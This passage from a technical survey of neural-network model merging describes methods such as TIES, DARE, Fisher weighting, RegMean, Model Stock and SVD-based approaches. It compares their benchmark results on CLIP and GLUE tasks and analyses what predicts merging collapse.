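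In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of these problems in eleven fine-tuned models. Keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries and setting the rest to zero barely changed the parents' average score. Reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of entries severely reduced performance, while reversing all the others had little effect. Even two trimmed task vectors had opposite signs for some weights, and the share of weights with such conflicts grew with the number of models. These tests show that a parent needs the right signs on its own large changes, but not that sign conflicts cause merges to fail. Later work has found that the amount of sign conflict is a poor predictor of failure.

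### TIES: trimming and electing signs

TIES-Merging (trim, elect sign and merge) addresses opposite signs and small changes. It builds the merged update in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, usually the top 20% by absolute size, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total as the elected sign. The side with the larger total movement wins, even if it has fewer models.
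3. For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

The developer multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the base model. In the four-weight example, trimming each vector to its two largest entries and setting λ to 1 gives the following merge.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A, trimmed | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
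| Task vector B, trimmed | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Elected sign | + | + | none | + |
| Merged update | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Merged model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The merged model has exactly A's values at weights 1 and 4 and B's value at weight 2. Trimming removes B's small changes to weights 1 and 3, and the sign vote then removes its change to weight 4. At weight 4, B has −0.10 and the merged model has 0.30, which is further from B's value than the 0.20 that simple addition gave. TIES resolves a conflict by keeping one model's change and discarding the other's, which helps only if the discarded change isn't essential to the model it came from.

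The third step differs between papers. Yadav and colleagues divide by the number of models that agree, whereas *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a formula that divides by the total number of models. The second formula would halve the update in the example to (0.10, 0.15, 0, 0.15). A larger λ does not fully correct this, because the shrinkage varies between entries. With eight parents, an entry that only one parent kept shrinks to an eighth of its size, while an entry that all eight agree on stays the same. Anyone comparing published TIES results, or copying their coefficients, should check which version the software uses.

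Yadav and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see how much each contributed. The table gives validation scores for merges of T5-base models and merges of (IA)³ modules, which are small sets of trained scaling factors that serve a similar purpose to LoRA adapters.

| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without electing signs | 73.1 | 69.6 |
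| Averaging in the trimmed zeros | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| With λ fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

In TIES, tuning the coefficient and leaving zeros out of the average mattered more than electing signs. Both affect the size of the merged update, so much of the benefit may come from undoing the shrinkage that averaging causes. The elected signs are often wrong. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the test score of the (IA)³ merge rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to that model's own 73.1. Getting the signs this way requires training on all the tasks together, and a developer who can do that has little need to merge.

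### DARE: dropping entries at random

DARE (drop and rescale) also addresses the many small changes, but removes entries at random. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divide the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries survive, each ten times its original size. The developer then merges the resulting vectors with task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

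Rescaling keeps the expected update unchanged. An entry δ becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ.

A linear layer computes sums of weights times inputs, so its expected output is unchanged as well. But a developer makes only one random draw, which can be far from the average. With a drop rate of 0.5, one possible draw for task vector A in the four-weight example is (0.40, 0, −0.10, 0), which doubles the change to weight 1 and drops the largest change, which is at weight 4.

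Each entry has a standard deviation of |δ|√(p/(1 − p)), which grows quickly with the drop rate p, from 3 times the entry's size at p = 0.9 to about 10 times at p = 0.99. Large layers average out much of this noise. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally to an output, the noise is about 5% of the intended change at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. With 768 inputs, as in the small language model BERT-base, it is about 36% at p = 0.99. This may be one reason larger models still work at higher drop rates. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the maths model WizardMath-70B still worked well with 99% of its task vector entries dropped, but the 7B and 13B versions did not.

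Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, proved a bound on DARE's output error. The bound grows with the drop rate p and with the size and spread of the products of task-vector entries and inputs. At a drop rate of 0.99, DARE cut a BERT model's score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 56.2 to 4.3, and its accuracy on SST-2, a two-way sentiment test, from 90.3% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. Rescaling by less than the standard 1/(1 − p) reduces noise but also shrinks the average update. With factors chosen on validation data, about 56 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2 instead of the standard 100, the scores recovered to 49.0 and 85.6%.

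DARE can fail at low drop rates too if the task vector's entries are large. Yu and colleagues computed a task vector for the coding model WizardCoder-Python-13B by subtracting Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, so many of the entries were above 0.01, whereas those computed from Code Llama were below 0.0002. Dropping 10% of the entries in the Llama 2 task vector lowered the score on the coding test HumanEval from 63.4 to zero. Yu and colleagues recommend DARE only where entries are mostly below about 0.002.

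Whether DARE reduces interference is less clear. When it drops 90% of the entries in each of two task vectors (p = 0.9), the remaining entries overlap at only about 1% of positions. But DARE also makes those entries ten times as large, so the expected sum equals the task arithmetic sum, conflicts included. Consistent with this, adding DARE to five merging methods on BERT-sized models changed average scores by between −0.03% and 0.84%. The largest gain was with TIES, whose later steps treat a thinned vector differently from a full one.

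The DARE results also complicate the case for trimming. In most of Yu and colleagues' tests, removing entries at random did less harm than removing the smallest ones, especially at high drop rates. Small changes may therefore matter collectively, even though a model can lose many of them with little effect.

### Fisher weighting and RegMean: using data

Trimming assumes that a small change is an unimportant one, but some weights affect the output much more than others. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, measure importance with the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to its outputs. A high value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions. Each merged weight is then a weighted average:

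θ_merged = (λ₁F₁θ₁ + … + λₙFₙθₙ) / (λ₁F₁ + … + λₙFₙ)

Here F₁ is the Fisher information of that weight in the first parent, and λ₁ sets the overall importance of that parent. In the four-weight example, parents A and B have 0.30 and −0.10 at weight 4. If the weight is nine times as important to A as to B, and the λs are equal, the merged value is 0.26 instead of the plain average of 0.10. This method addresses unequal magnitudes and uninformative changes, since a large change to an unimportant weight has little effect on the merged value.

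Fisher weighting needs example inputs from each parent's training data, but not their labels, because it uses the model's predictions instead. It also needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes about as much compute as training on those examples once. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this computation by reusing the squared gradients that common training optimisers already keep. In a merge of eight T5-Large models, this substitute did considerably better than the usual Fisher estimate, but it only works if each parent's developer has saved the optimiser's state.

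RegMean, introduced in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022), uses data to match outputs instead. For each linear layer, it looks for the single weight matrix W whose outputs are closest to those of every parent's layer on that parent's own inputs. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (X₁ᵀX₁ + … + XₙᵀXₙ)⁻¹ (X₁ᵀX₁W₁ + … + XₙᵀXₙWₙ)

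Each row of X₁ holds the layer's inputs for one example in the first parent. If task A's inputs use only the first feature and task B's use only the second, RegMean takes the first row of weights from A and the second from B, so the merged layer reproduces both parents' outputs exactly.

RegMean needs no labels or gradients, only enough inputs to compute the matrices XᵀX. A parent model's developer could publish these matrices without the examples, though for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer they hold as many numbers as the weights do. The method also shrinks the off-diagonal entries of these matrices, usually by 10%, because the exact solution produced broken models for some architectures. *RegMean++* (2025) notes that weights outside the linear layers get a plain average. RegMean also assumes that each layer receives the same inputs as it did in its parent model, but merging the earlier layers changes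 those inputs.

### Model Stock: averaging away noise

*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) sets how far to move from the base model by how much the task vectors differ. Jang and colleagues developed the method for models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The task vectors of these models have nearly the same length in each layer, and the angle θ between any two is nearly constant. Jang and colleagues explain this by treating each task vector as a common centre plus random noise, with the noise perpendicular to the centre and to the other models' noise. They also found that weights closer to the centre perform better.

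Averaging N models removes part of the noise, and moving the average towards the base model brings it closer still to the centre. The best share t of the average follows from the angle alone:

θ_merged = t × (average of the parents) + (1 − t) × θ₀, where t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

(θ stands for weights on the left and in θ₀, and for the angle inside the cosine.) The developer computes t separately for each layer, without validation data. For two models at 60°, t is 2/3. On ImageNet, two fine-tuning runs merged this way during training reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a plain average of 48 models and 80.4% for a greedy soup chosen from those 48.

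When the parents have learned different tasks, the formula treats what is specific to each task as noise. If eight task vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.05, which is typical of unrelated tasks, then t is about 0.30 and each task vector gets a coefficient of only 0.037. If the task vectors are perpendicular, t is 0 and the merge returns the base model. Model Stock is therefore much better suited to merging models fine-tuned on the same task than to combining different skills.

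### Singular value decomposition

The methods so far treat a task vector as a long list of numbers, but most of those numbers belong to weight matrices, and a matrix has structure that a list hides. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. All the u and v vectors have length 1. The v vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u vectors. The numbers σ, called singular values, are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first.

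Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) to (2, −2), so it stretches the first direction by 4 and the second by 2. These are its singular values, and the decomposition is

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first pattern accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the matrix's squared size. Fine-tuning often concentrates a task matrix (the part of a task vector that belongs to one weight matrix) in a few such patterns. *Subspace methods* merge by adjusting these patterns instead of individual entries.

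### TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting

TSV-Merge (from "task singular vectors"), which Crisostomi presents in detail, addresses a more general form of conflict than opposite signs. Two parents may respond to overlapping input directions, or write to overlapping output directions, even if few individual entries clash. With N parents, the method keeps the largest 1/N of each task matrix's patterns. It then puts all the parents' output directions side by side in a matrix U, their input directions in V, and their singular values in a diagonal matrix Σ. The directions from one parent are perpendicular to one another but not to those from other parents, so TSV-Merge replaces U and V by the closest matrices whose columns are all perpendicular:

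if U = PDQᵀ is the SVD of U, then U⊥ = PQᵀ, and likewise for V

Δ_merged = U⊥ Σ V⊥ᵀ

For instance, if A's main input direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8), the method turns them into (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Each direction turns by about 18°, and an input along one of the new directions no longer triggers the other parent's pattern. Real inputs don't line up neatly with singular directions, so the protection is only approximate, and turning the directions changes what each parent learned.

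Iso-C (isotropic merging in the common subspace) deals with unequal magnitudes. When several parents share a pattern, adding their task matrices makes it large, while patterns that only one parent needs stay small. Iso-C adds the task matrices, takes the SVD of the sum, and sets every singular value to their average, σ̄:

Δ₁ + … + Δₙ = UΣVᵀ, and Δ_merged = σ̄UVᵀ

The example matrix, [3 1; 1 3], has singular values of 4 and 2. Setting both to 3 turns it into [3 0; 0 3]. As in task arithmetic, the developer then picks a coefficient for the merged matrix.

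Subspace Boosting makes a gentler change. It leaves the largest singular values of the merged matrix alone and raises the small ones, which would otherwise leave the merge dependent on only a few directions:

σⱼ becomes max(σⱼ, σ_c)

The cutoff c is the smallest number of leading singular values whose sum reaches a chosen share of the total. If the share is 60%, the first value in the example matrix is enough (4 out of 6, or 67%), so both values become 4. Raising the smaller singular values recovers weak but useful directions, but it also amplifies any noise in them.

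### KnOTS for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters need different treatment because each one changes only a few directions in a matrix, and separately trained adapters often use different ones. KnOTS places the adapters' updates, Δᵢ = BᵢAᵢ, side by side and takes one SVD of the whole:

[Δ₁ | Δ₂ | … | Δₙ] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ | V₂ᵀ | … | Vₙᵀ]

All the adapters now share the output directions U and the scales Σ, and differ only in their own Vᵢ. The developer merges these Vᵢ with an existing method, such as TIES, and multiplies back:

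Δ_merged = UΣV_mergedᵀ

The change of coordinates does not affect plain addition, since UΣ(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ equals Δ₁ + Δ₂. It makes trimming and sign elections, which compare entries, more meaningful because the same position now refers to the same output direction in every adapter.

*Dual-Tuned Experts* (Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for such methods. It merged models for eight image tasks, using the small CLIP model ViT-B/32. With full fine-tuning, TSV-Merge beat task arithmetic by 13.2 points. With LoRA adapters of rank 16, its lead was only 1.4 points (75.9% to 74.5%), and Iso-C fell to 69.4%. Eight such adapters span at most 128 directions, which leaves at least 640 directions in a 768 by 768 matrix that no adapter learned. Iso-C may do badly because it gives these directions the same weight as the rest. Merging in Core Space, a smaller set of coordinates that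 covers only the adapters' own directions, raised Iso-C to 74.9% and TSV-Merge to 78.9%.

### ResMerge for models trained by reinforcement learning

Subspace methods usually assume that the largest patterns hold most of a task's skill. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fails for language models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from scores on the answers they generate. It split each task matrix into its single largest pattern, the head, and everything else, the residual. Either part alone recovered much of the parent's ability, more so than in models fine-tuned on example answers. The heads also conflicted more sharply when merged.

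ResMerge therefore builds the merge mainly from the residuals. It scales each one to length 1, giving qᵢ, and finds their shared direction q, which is the sum of the qᵢ scaled to length 1. The main part of the update is

A = c^β × n × q,

where n is the average length of the residuals and c is the average cosine between each qᵢ and q. Low agreement makes c small and shrinks the update. If β were 1, A would be the plain average of the residuals after giving them equal lengths, which stops a parent with large changes from dominating. ResMerge sets β between 0.7 and 1, which makes the update somewhat longer. For three perpendicular residuals, the increase is about 11%.

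The method then adds back a little of the heads:

C = 0.2 × S × ‖A‖ × H̄/‖H̄‖

H̄ is the average head, and S is the average cosine between pairs of heads, with negative cosines counted as zero. The correction C is zero if no pair of heads has a positive cosine, and its length is at most a fifth of A's. The merged matrix is the base matrix plus A and C.

Sun and colleagues merged three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the scores on twelve tests of tool use, maths, science and coding.

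| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 |
| Best parent | 41.1 |
| TIES | 32.8 |
| TSV-Merge | 36.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 38.7 |
| Iso-C | 38.9 |
| ResMerge without the heads | 40.2 |
| ResMerge | 41.1 |

ResMerge matched the best parent, but some of the tests are short. The two AIME maths tests have 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises a test's score by 3.3 points. TIES and TSV-Merge have low averages largely because they did poorly on tool use, like one of the three parents, which was nearly useless at it. TIES scored zero on two of the four tool-use tests, even though the other two parents scored 47% to 56% on them.

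### Results on the CLIP suites

Most of these methods became known for their results on CLIP image classifiers. The standard test uses Ilharco and colleagues' eight tasks, and larger suites of 14 and 20 tasks add datasets such as food photographs, Japanese characters and facial expressions. Yadav and colleagues compared the older methods on the eight-task suite, using validation data to choose settings.

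| Method | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher weighting | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| RegMean | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| TIES | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Separate parents | 90.5 | 94.2 |

Fisher weighting did worse than task arithmetic despite using more information, and RegMean beat task arithmetic only on the smaller model. TIES had a clearer advantage when there was no validation data for tuning. With fixed settings on ViT-B/32, TIES scored 72.4%, while task arithmetic with a recommended coefficient of 0.4 scored 60.4%, which was worse than plain averaging.

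Georgakilas and colleagues tested newer methods on all three suites. For the last row of their results, they left the base model unchanged and trained only a classifier for each task, with no merging.

| Method | B/32, 8 tasks | B/32, 14 | B/32, 20 | L/14, 8 tasks | L/14, 14 | L/14, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Plain average | 65.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 71.4 |
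| Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 64.9 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| TIES | 73.4 | 65.0 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| TSV-Merge | 83.3 | 79.6 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 86.4 |
| Iso-C | 83.7 | 78.9 | 74.1 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| Separate parents | 90.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Base model with trained classifiers | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.9 |

TIES improved on task arithmetic by at most 3.3 points and was worse in one of the six columns. The two subspace methods gained between 7 and 16 points, and TSV-Merge's lead grew as tasks were added. On the larger model with 20 tasks, TSV-Merge had a retention of 0.92 and kept 74% of fine-tuning's improvement over the base model, compared with 30% for task arithmetic. On the smaller model, TSV-Merge kept 61% and task arithmetic kept 15%. The comparison did not include Subspace Boosting or KnOTS.

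### What the CLIP suites assume

These suites make merging easier because their tasks are mostly distinct, so each parent has its own kind of input. The tests also identify each image's task and supply a separate classifier, or *classification head*, for that task. A merged model shown a handwritten digit therefore chooses only among the ten digits and cannot answer "forest" or "stop sign".

Georgakilas and colleagues tested merged models without specifying the task by putting the labels of all eight tasks into one list. On ViT-B/32, task arithmetic dropped from 70.1% to 63.6%, TIES from 73.4% to 67.0%, TSV-Merge from 83.3% to 77.2%, and Iso-C from 83.7% to 78.3%. Every method lost 5 to 7 points, but their order stayed the same, so the advantage of the subspace methods does not depend on knowing the task.

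Because each task has its own classifier, a simple alternative to merging is to train only the classifiers and leave the base model unchanged. With 20 tasks, this beat every merge in the table, scoring 5.0 points above TSV-Merge on the smaller model and 1.6 above it on the larger. Unlike merging, it needs labelled data for each task, but it is worth trying first when such data is available. With eight tasks, the subspace methods did better, partly because some tasks, such as reading house numbers, need changes inside the network as well as a new classifier.

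How developers train the parent models can matter more than how they merge them. Georgakilas and colleagues trained each task's classifier first, then froze it while fine-tuning the rest of the model. The parents' accuracy barely changed, but with 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, the merged model's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 81.2% with task arithmetic and from 76.7% to 84.7% with TSV-Merge, narrowing the gap between the two methods from 15.9 points to 3.5. Part of this gain comes from the better classifiers, since the unchanged base model with trained classifiers still scored slightly higher than task arithmetic.

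Results on CLIP may also overstate how well these methods work on other models. On DINOv2, an image model without a text encoder, each task has a trained classifier that may no longer suit the merged network. With eight tasks and ordinary training, retention on DINOv2 was 0.49 for task arithmetic and 0.88 for Iso-C, compared with 0.78 and 0.93 on CLIP's ViT-B/32. General-purpose language models depart further from the assumptions, since the parent models' skills overlap and no separate head limits the possible answers. On public language-model checkpoints, Hitit and colleagues found that only task arithmetic gave reliable gains.

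## Predicting which models will merge well

Merging software doesn't warn developers when two models are incompatible, so they usually find out only by testing the merged model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged two public models built on Qwen2.5-7B, one specialised in maths and one in code. The parents scored 84.4% and 81.8% on the maths test GSM8K, but merging them with task arithmetic produced a model that scored 22.0%. Merging the same pair with TIES produced one that scored 67.2%, so changing the method can recover much of the accuracy lost in some failed merges.

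In *merging collapse*, performance on some task drops sharply whichever merging method the developer uses. If the models cause this rather than the method, a developer might be able to predict it before merging. Researchers have proposed predictors based on the parent models' weights, activations and training, and on the base model's existing knowledge, but they disagree about which matters most.

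### Collapse on eight language tasks

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for merging collapse in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned eight language models, from T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each of eight GLUE tasks, then merged each model's eight fine-tuned copies by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP.

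The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. MNLI, RTE and WNLI test whether one text follows from another, and QNLI tests whether a passage answers a question. MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP does the same for questions. CoLA tests grammar and SST-2 tests sentiment. The last column gives the score on GLUE's validation data for a model that always gives the most common answer.

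| Task | Parent (%) | Plain average (%) | Retention, average | Retention, TIES | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50.9 |
| RTE | 89.9 | 88.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 52.7 |
| CoLA | 86.1 | 82.5 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 69.1 |
| MNLI | 90.8 | 86.1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 35.4 |
| QNLI | 95.3 | 88.3 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 50.5 |
| MRPC | 88.0 | 74.0 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 68.4 |
| QQP | 88.0 | 63.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 63.2 |
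| WNLI | 78.9 | 19.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 56.3 |

Merging barely reduced performance on sentiment and RTE, but both methods did badly on QQP and WNLI. To test whether the task or the method accounted for the losses, Cao and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. The p-value was about 10⁻³⁶ when they grouped the losses by task and 0.575 when they grouped them by method.

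The reported p-value of 0.575 for merging method is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages. Across the eight models, DARE lost about 42% of the parents' scores, while the other four methods lost 21% to 24%. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value far below 0.001 when DARE is included, so the reported value probably excludes DARE. The other four methods lost similar amounts on average but could differ a lot on a single task, as they did on CoLA and QNLI.

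Cao and colleagues also drew 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection trained on Mistral-7B, and merged each group with three methods. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its parent adapter's score. The losses again depended on the task (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷), with no significant effect of merging method (p = 0.987).

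### Constant and reversed answers

All five merges of Qwen2.5-7B almost certainly answered "not a duplicate" for every question pair in QQP, one of the GLUE tasks. They scored exactly 63.2%, which is the share of pairs in the validation data that are not duplicates (25,545 of 40,430). This explains some of the worst GLUE scores more simply than incompatible skills would.

The retention of 0.72 therefore overstates how well these merges performed, since they showed no ability to tell duplicates from other pairs. They may still have that ability, because a merged model could give real duplicates a higher probability than other pairs, but never one high enough to change its answer. Comparing those probabilities would show whether this happens, and if so, moving the cutoff would repair much of the loss. Not all merges fail this way. At 14B, TIES and DARE reached 70.8% and 76.0% on QQP.

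More strangely, the plain averages scored below chance on WNLI, with 38.0% at 3B, 19.7% at 7B and 12.7% at 14B. WNLI has two possible answers, so a model that had lost the skill should score around 50%. The validation set has only 71 examples, but the 14B average got 9 right, which is far too few for guessing. Reversing every answer would give 80.3% at 7B and 87.3% at 14B, slightly more than the parents' 78.9% and 84.5%.

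A mismatch in answer labels would produce this pattern. In GLUE's numerical coding, 1 means "follows" in WNLI, but 0 means "follows" in RTE, QNLI and MNLI. If the parent models learned to answer with these numbers, a merged model could work out the correct WNLI answer but output the number that the other tasks use for it. Cao and colleagues do not give their prompts or label wording, so this is a conjecture. Some WNLI validation examples are also known to reuse training sentences with the opposite answer, which penalises memorisation and could contribute to the pattern.

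DARE's results also suggest a problem with answer format. Its 7B merge scored 0.0% on both CoLA and SST-2. Guessing between two answers would almost never score zero on hundreds of examples, so the model was probably writing something that the scoring program did not accept.

Wrong labels cannot explain every collapse. Lee and colleagues' maths-and-code merge also fell to 13.4% on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work, while its parents scored 34.1% and 59.8%. On a classification task, however, a collapse can mean a lost skill, a shifted preference or a mislabelled answer, and these need different remedies. Counting how often the merged model gives each answer is usually enough to reveal a shifted preference or mislabelling.

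### Distance between hidden states

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one of its inner layers. Cao and colleagues used the distance between parents' hidden states to predict which tasks would lose performance after merging. They took five examples from each of the eight tasks, ran every parent on all 40, and averaged the distance between the final-layer states of each pair of parents. They then rescaled these averages into similarities, from 1 for the closest pair to 0 for the furthest.

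One test compared hidden-state similarity with four measures of weight conflict, including the share of opposite signs and the cosine similarity of the task vectors, across all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B parents. Hidden-state similarity correlated with the merging loss for every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. None of the weight measures correlated significantly with the loss for any method at the usual threshold of 0.05.

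The contrast is less sharp than it looks from the p-values. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the best weight measure's p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The pairs are also not independent, because each parent appears in seven of them.

For merges of eight models, each task's difficulty score is 1 divided by its average similarity to the others. WNLI scored 4.89 and QQP 2.51, while the other six tasks scored between 1.47 and 1.78. These scores correlate at about 0.89 with the smallest loss that any method achieved on each task. Without WNLI and QQP, the correlation falls to about 0.6, which could easily be chance with only six tasks.

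Most of the GLUE correlation comes from the two tasks with suspect scores. The final layer's state also determines the next token, so a parent model that uses different answer labels would look dissimilar even if its skill were compatible. RTE and WNLI both test whether one text follows from another, yet their similarity was only 0.04.

Difficulty correlated with loss in all three groups of LoRA adapters that Cao and colleagues measured. In one group, however, it was useful for predicting the most severe loss but not the moderate ones. The task with a difficulty of 8.15 lost 76% of its score under plain averaging. Two other tasks lost 30% and 40% with difficulties of only 1.62 and 1.94, while a task with a difficulty of 2.78 lost 9%.

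They also tried replacing the most difficult task in another group with a more compatible one. Under TIES, the worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. Replacing a task that had lost most of its score would probably have helped regardless of compatibility, and they did not compare these results with a random replacement.

### The rate-distortion theorem

Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why distant hidden states lead to collapse. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two parents' hidden states, as a root mean square over inputs. For a merged model, let D be the mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of the parent it matches worst. If each hidden state has d numbers, the theorem puts the smallest achievable D between two limits:

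¼Δ² ≤ D_min ≤ [d / (2(d + 1))] Δ²

The fraction on the right is very close to one half for a language model, where d is in the thousands. In the theorem, the right-hand limit is a level that some merge can reach, and the lower bound for all merges is Δ²/4. Cao and colleagues instead describe the right-hand limit as the lower bound in their introduction.

If two parents are Δ apart, any third model must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, and squaring that gives a lower bound of ¼Δ². The bound holds without any assumption about weights, so it also applies to a model trained on all the tasks together. The theorem also states that ¼Δ² is the minimum attainable value, which is true for two parents if their midpoint is available, but not in general. If three parents are all Δ apart, the best possible point is the centre of the equilateral triangle they form, where D is ⅓Δ².

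**The reachable level.** The right-hand limit comes from Jung's 1901 theorem about the smallest ball that encloses a set of points. The centre of that ball is a weighted average of the points. To turn that centre into a merged model, Cao and colleagues assume that averaging the parents' weights also averages their hidden states. They derive this from linear mode connectivity, but equal loss along the line between the parents' weights does not imply that their hidden states average too.

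Averaging two models' weights can keep the error at zero without averaging their hidden states. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w twice, so that an input of 1 gives a hidden state of w², and any positive output counts as correct. Parent models with w = 1 and w = 3 have hidden states of 1 and 9, which average 5. Every weight between 1 and 3 gives zero error, but the average weight, 2, gives a hidden state of 4.

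The proof also chooses the centre of the ball separately for each input, whereas a merge has to use the same coefficients for all inputs. This part can be repaired. If hidden states really were linear in the weights, one could join each parent's states on all inputs into a single long vector and apply Jung's theorem to those vectors. For N parents, the reachable level is then

[(N − 1) / (2N)] Δ²,

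which is 0.25Δ² for two parents and about 0.44Δ² for eight. The size of the hidden state drops out, and the number of parents takes its place.

The theorem assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low loss. If that were true on all the tasks, a plain average could not collapse, so the theorem does not apply to the failures it is meant to explain. A large D also does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because the later computation may not depend on the directions in which the states differ.

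The name "rate-distortion" comes from a further claim about how much extra information is needed to select which parent a model should imitate. Cao and colleagues claim that N parents require at least log₂N bits whenever D must be below the minimum for a single merge. This bound is too high. For four parents it gives 2 bits, but if the parents form two close pairs, one bit is enough to choose between two merged models, one for each pair.

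How far real hidden states depart from linearity is a question for measurement. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, trained LoRA adapters for six tasks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and ran the same prompts through the base model, each parent and the merge. If hidden states were linear in the weights, the following quantity would be zero at every layer:

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

Here h_AB is the merged model's hidden state, h_A and h_B are the parents', and h_0 is the base model's. The merged states had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 with their linear predictions, so Cao and colleagues' assumption was roughly right for these merges.

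Zhu then subtracted the interaction term I from the hidden states of collapsed merges as they ran, but this recovered none of the lost performance. In these cases, the damage came from the changes each task vector makes by itself rather than from an interaction between them. A measure of how far the merged model's hidden states had moved correctly ranked merging methods on maths and coding tests, but a developer has to build the merge before measuring it.

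### Whether mergeability belongs to one model

If the damage from merging comes mostly from each task vector's own changes, some models might merge well with almost any other model. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea. They defined a model's *mergeability score* as its average score on its own task over repeated merges with randomly chosen partners.

One study started with 1,931 factual questions about people, places and works, each with eight possible answers. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,107 of them correctly. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and kept the 639 adapters that corrected the model's answer. They merged each adapter with 50 random others using KnOTS, repeated this several times, and recorded how often the merged model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

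The adapters' scores varied much more than luck alone would explain, so some adapters survive merging more reliably than others. The best predictor of survival was the gap in probability between the base model's top choice and the correct answer. Adapters that had to close only a small gap survived more often. The size of the weight change barely correlated with the score (0.10).

They found a similar trend in 81 adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, each with at least 99% accuracy on its own task. Tasks that the base model already did well had higher scores after merging. Part of this trend is automatic, because these scores, like retention, include what the base model could already do. The factual questions avoid this problem because the base model got all of them wrong. Even on those questions, an adapter that needs only a small shift in probability can lose most of its effect and still succeed.

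Rahamim and colleagues tested whether partners matter by combining the adapters that had survived every merge with groups of low-, medium- and high-scoring partners. The surviving adapters' accuracy hardly changed. But these adapters had already proved robust to random partners, so the test does not show whether the choice of partners affects an adapter that survives half its merges. When they used plain averaging instead of KnOTS, the link with the base model's knowledge disappeared. Averaging left few adapters with intermediate scores, which they suggest made the estimate unreliable.

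### Predictors that change with the method

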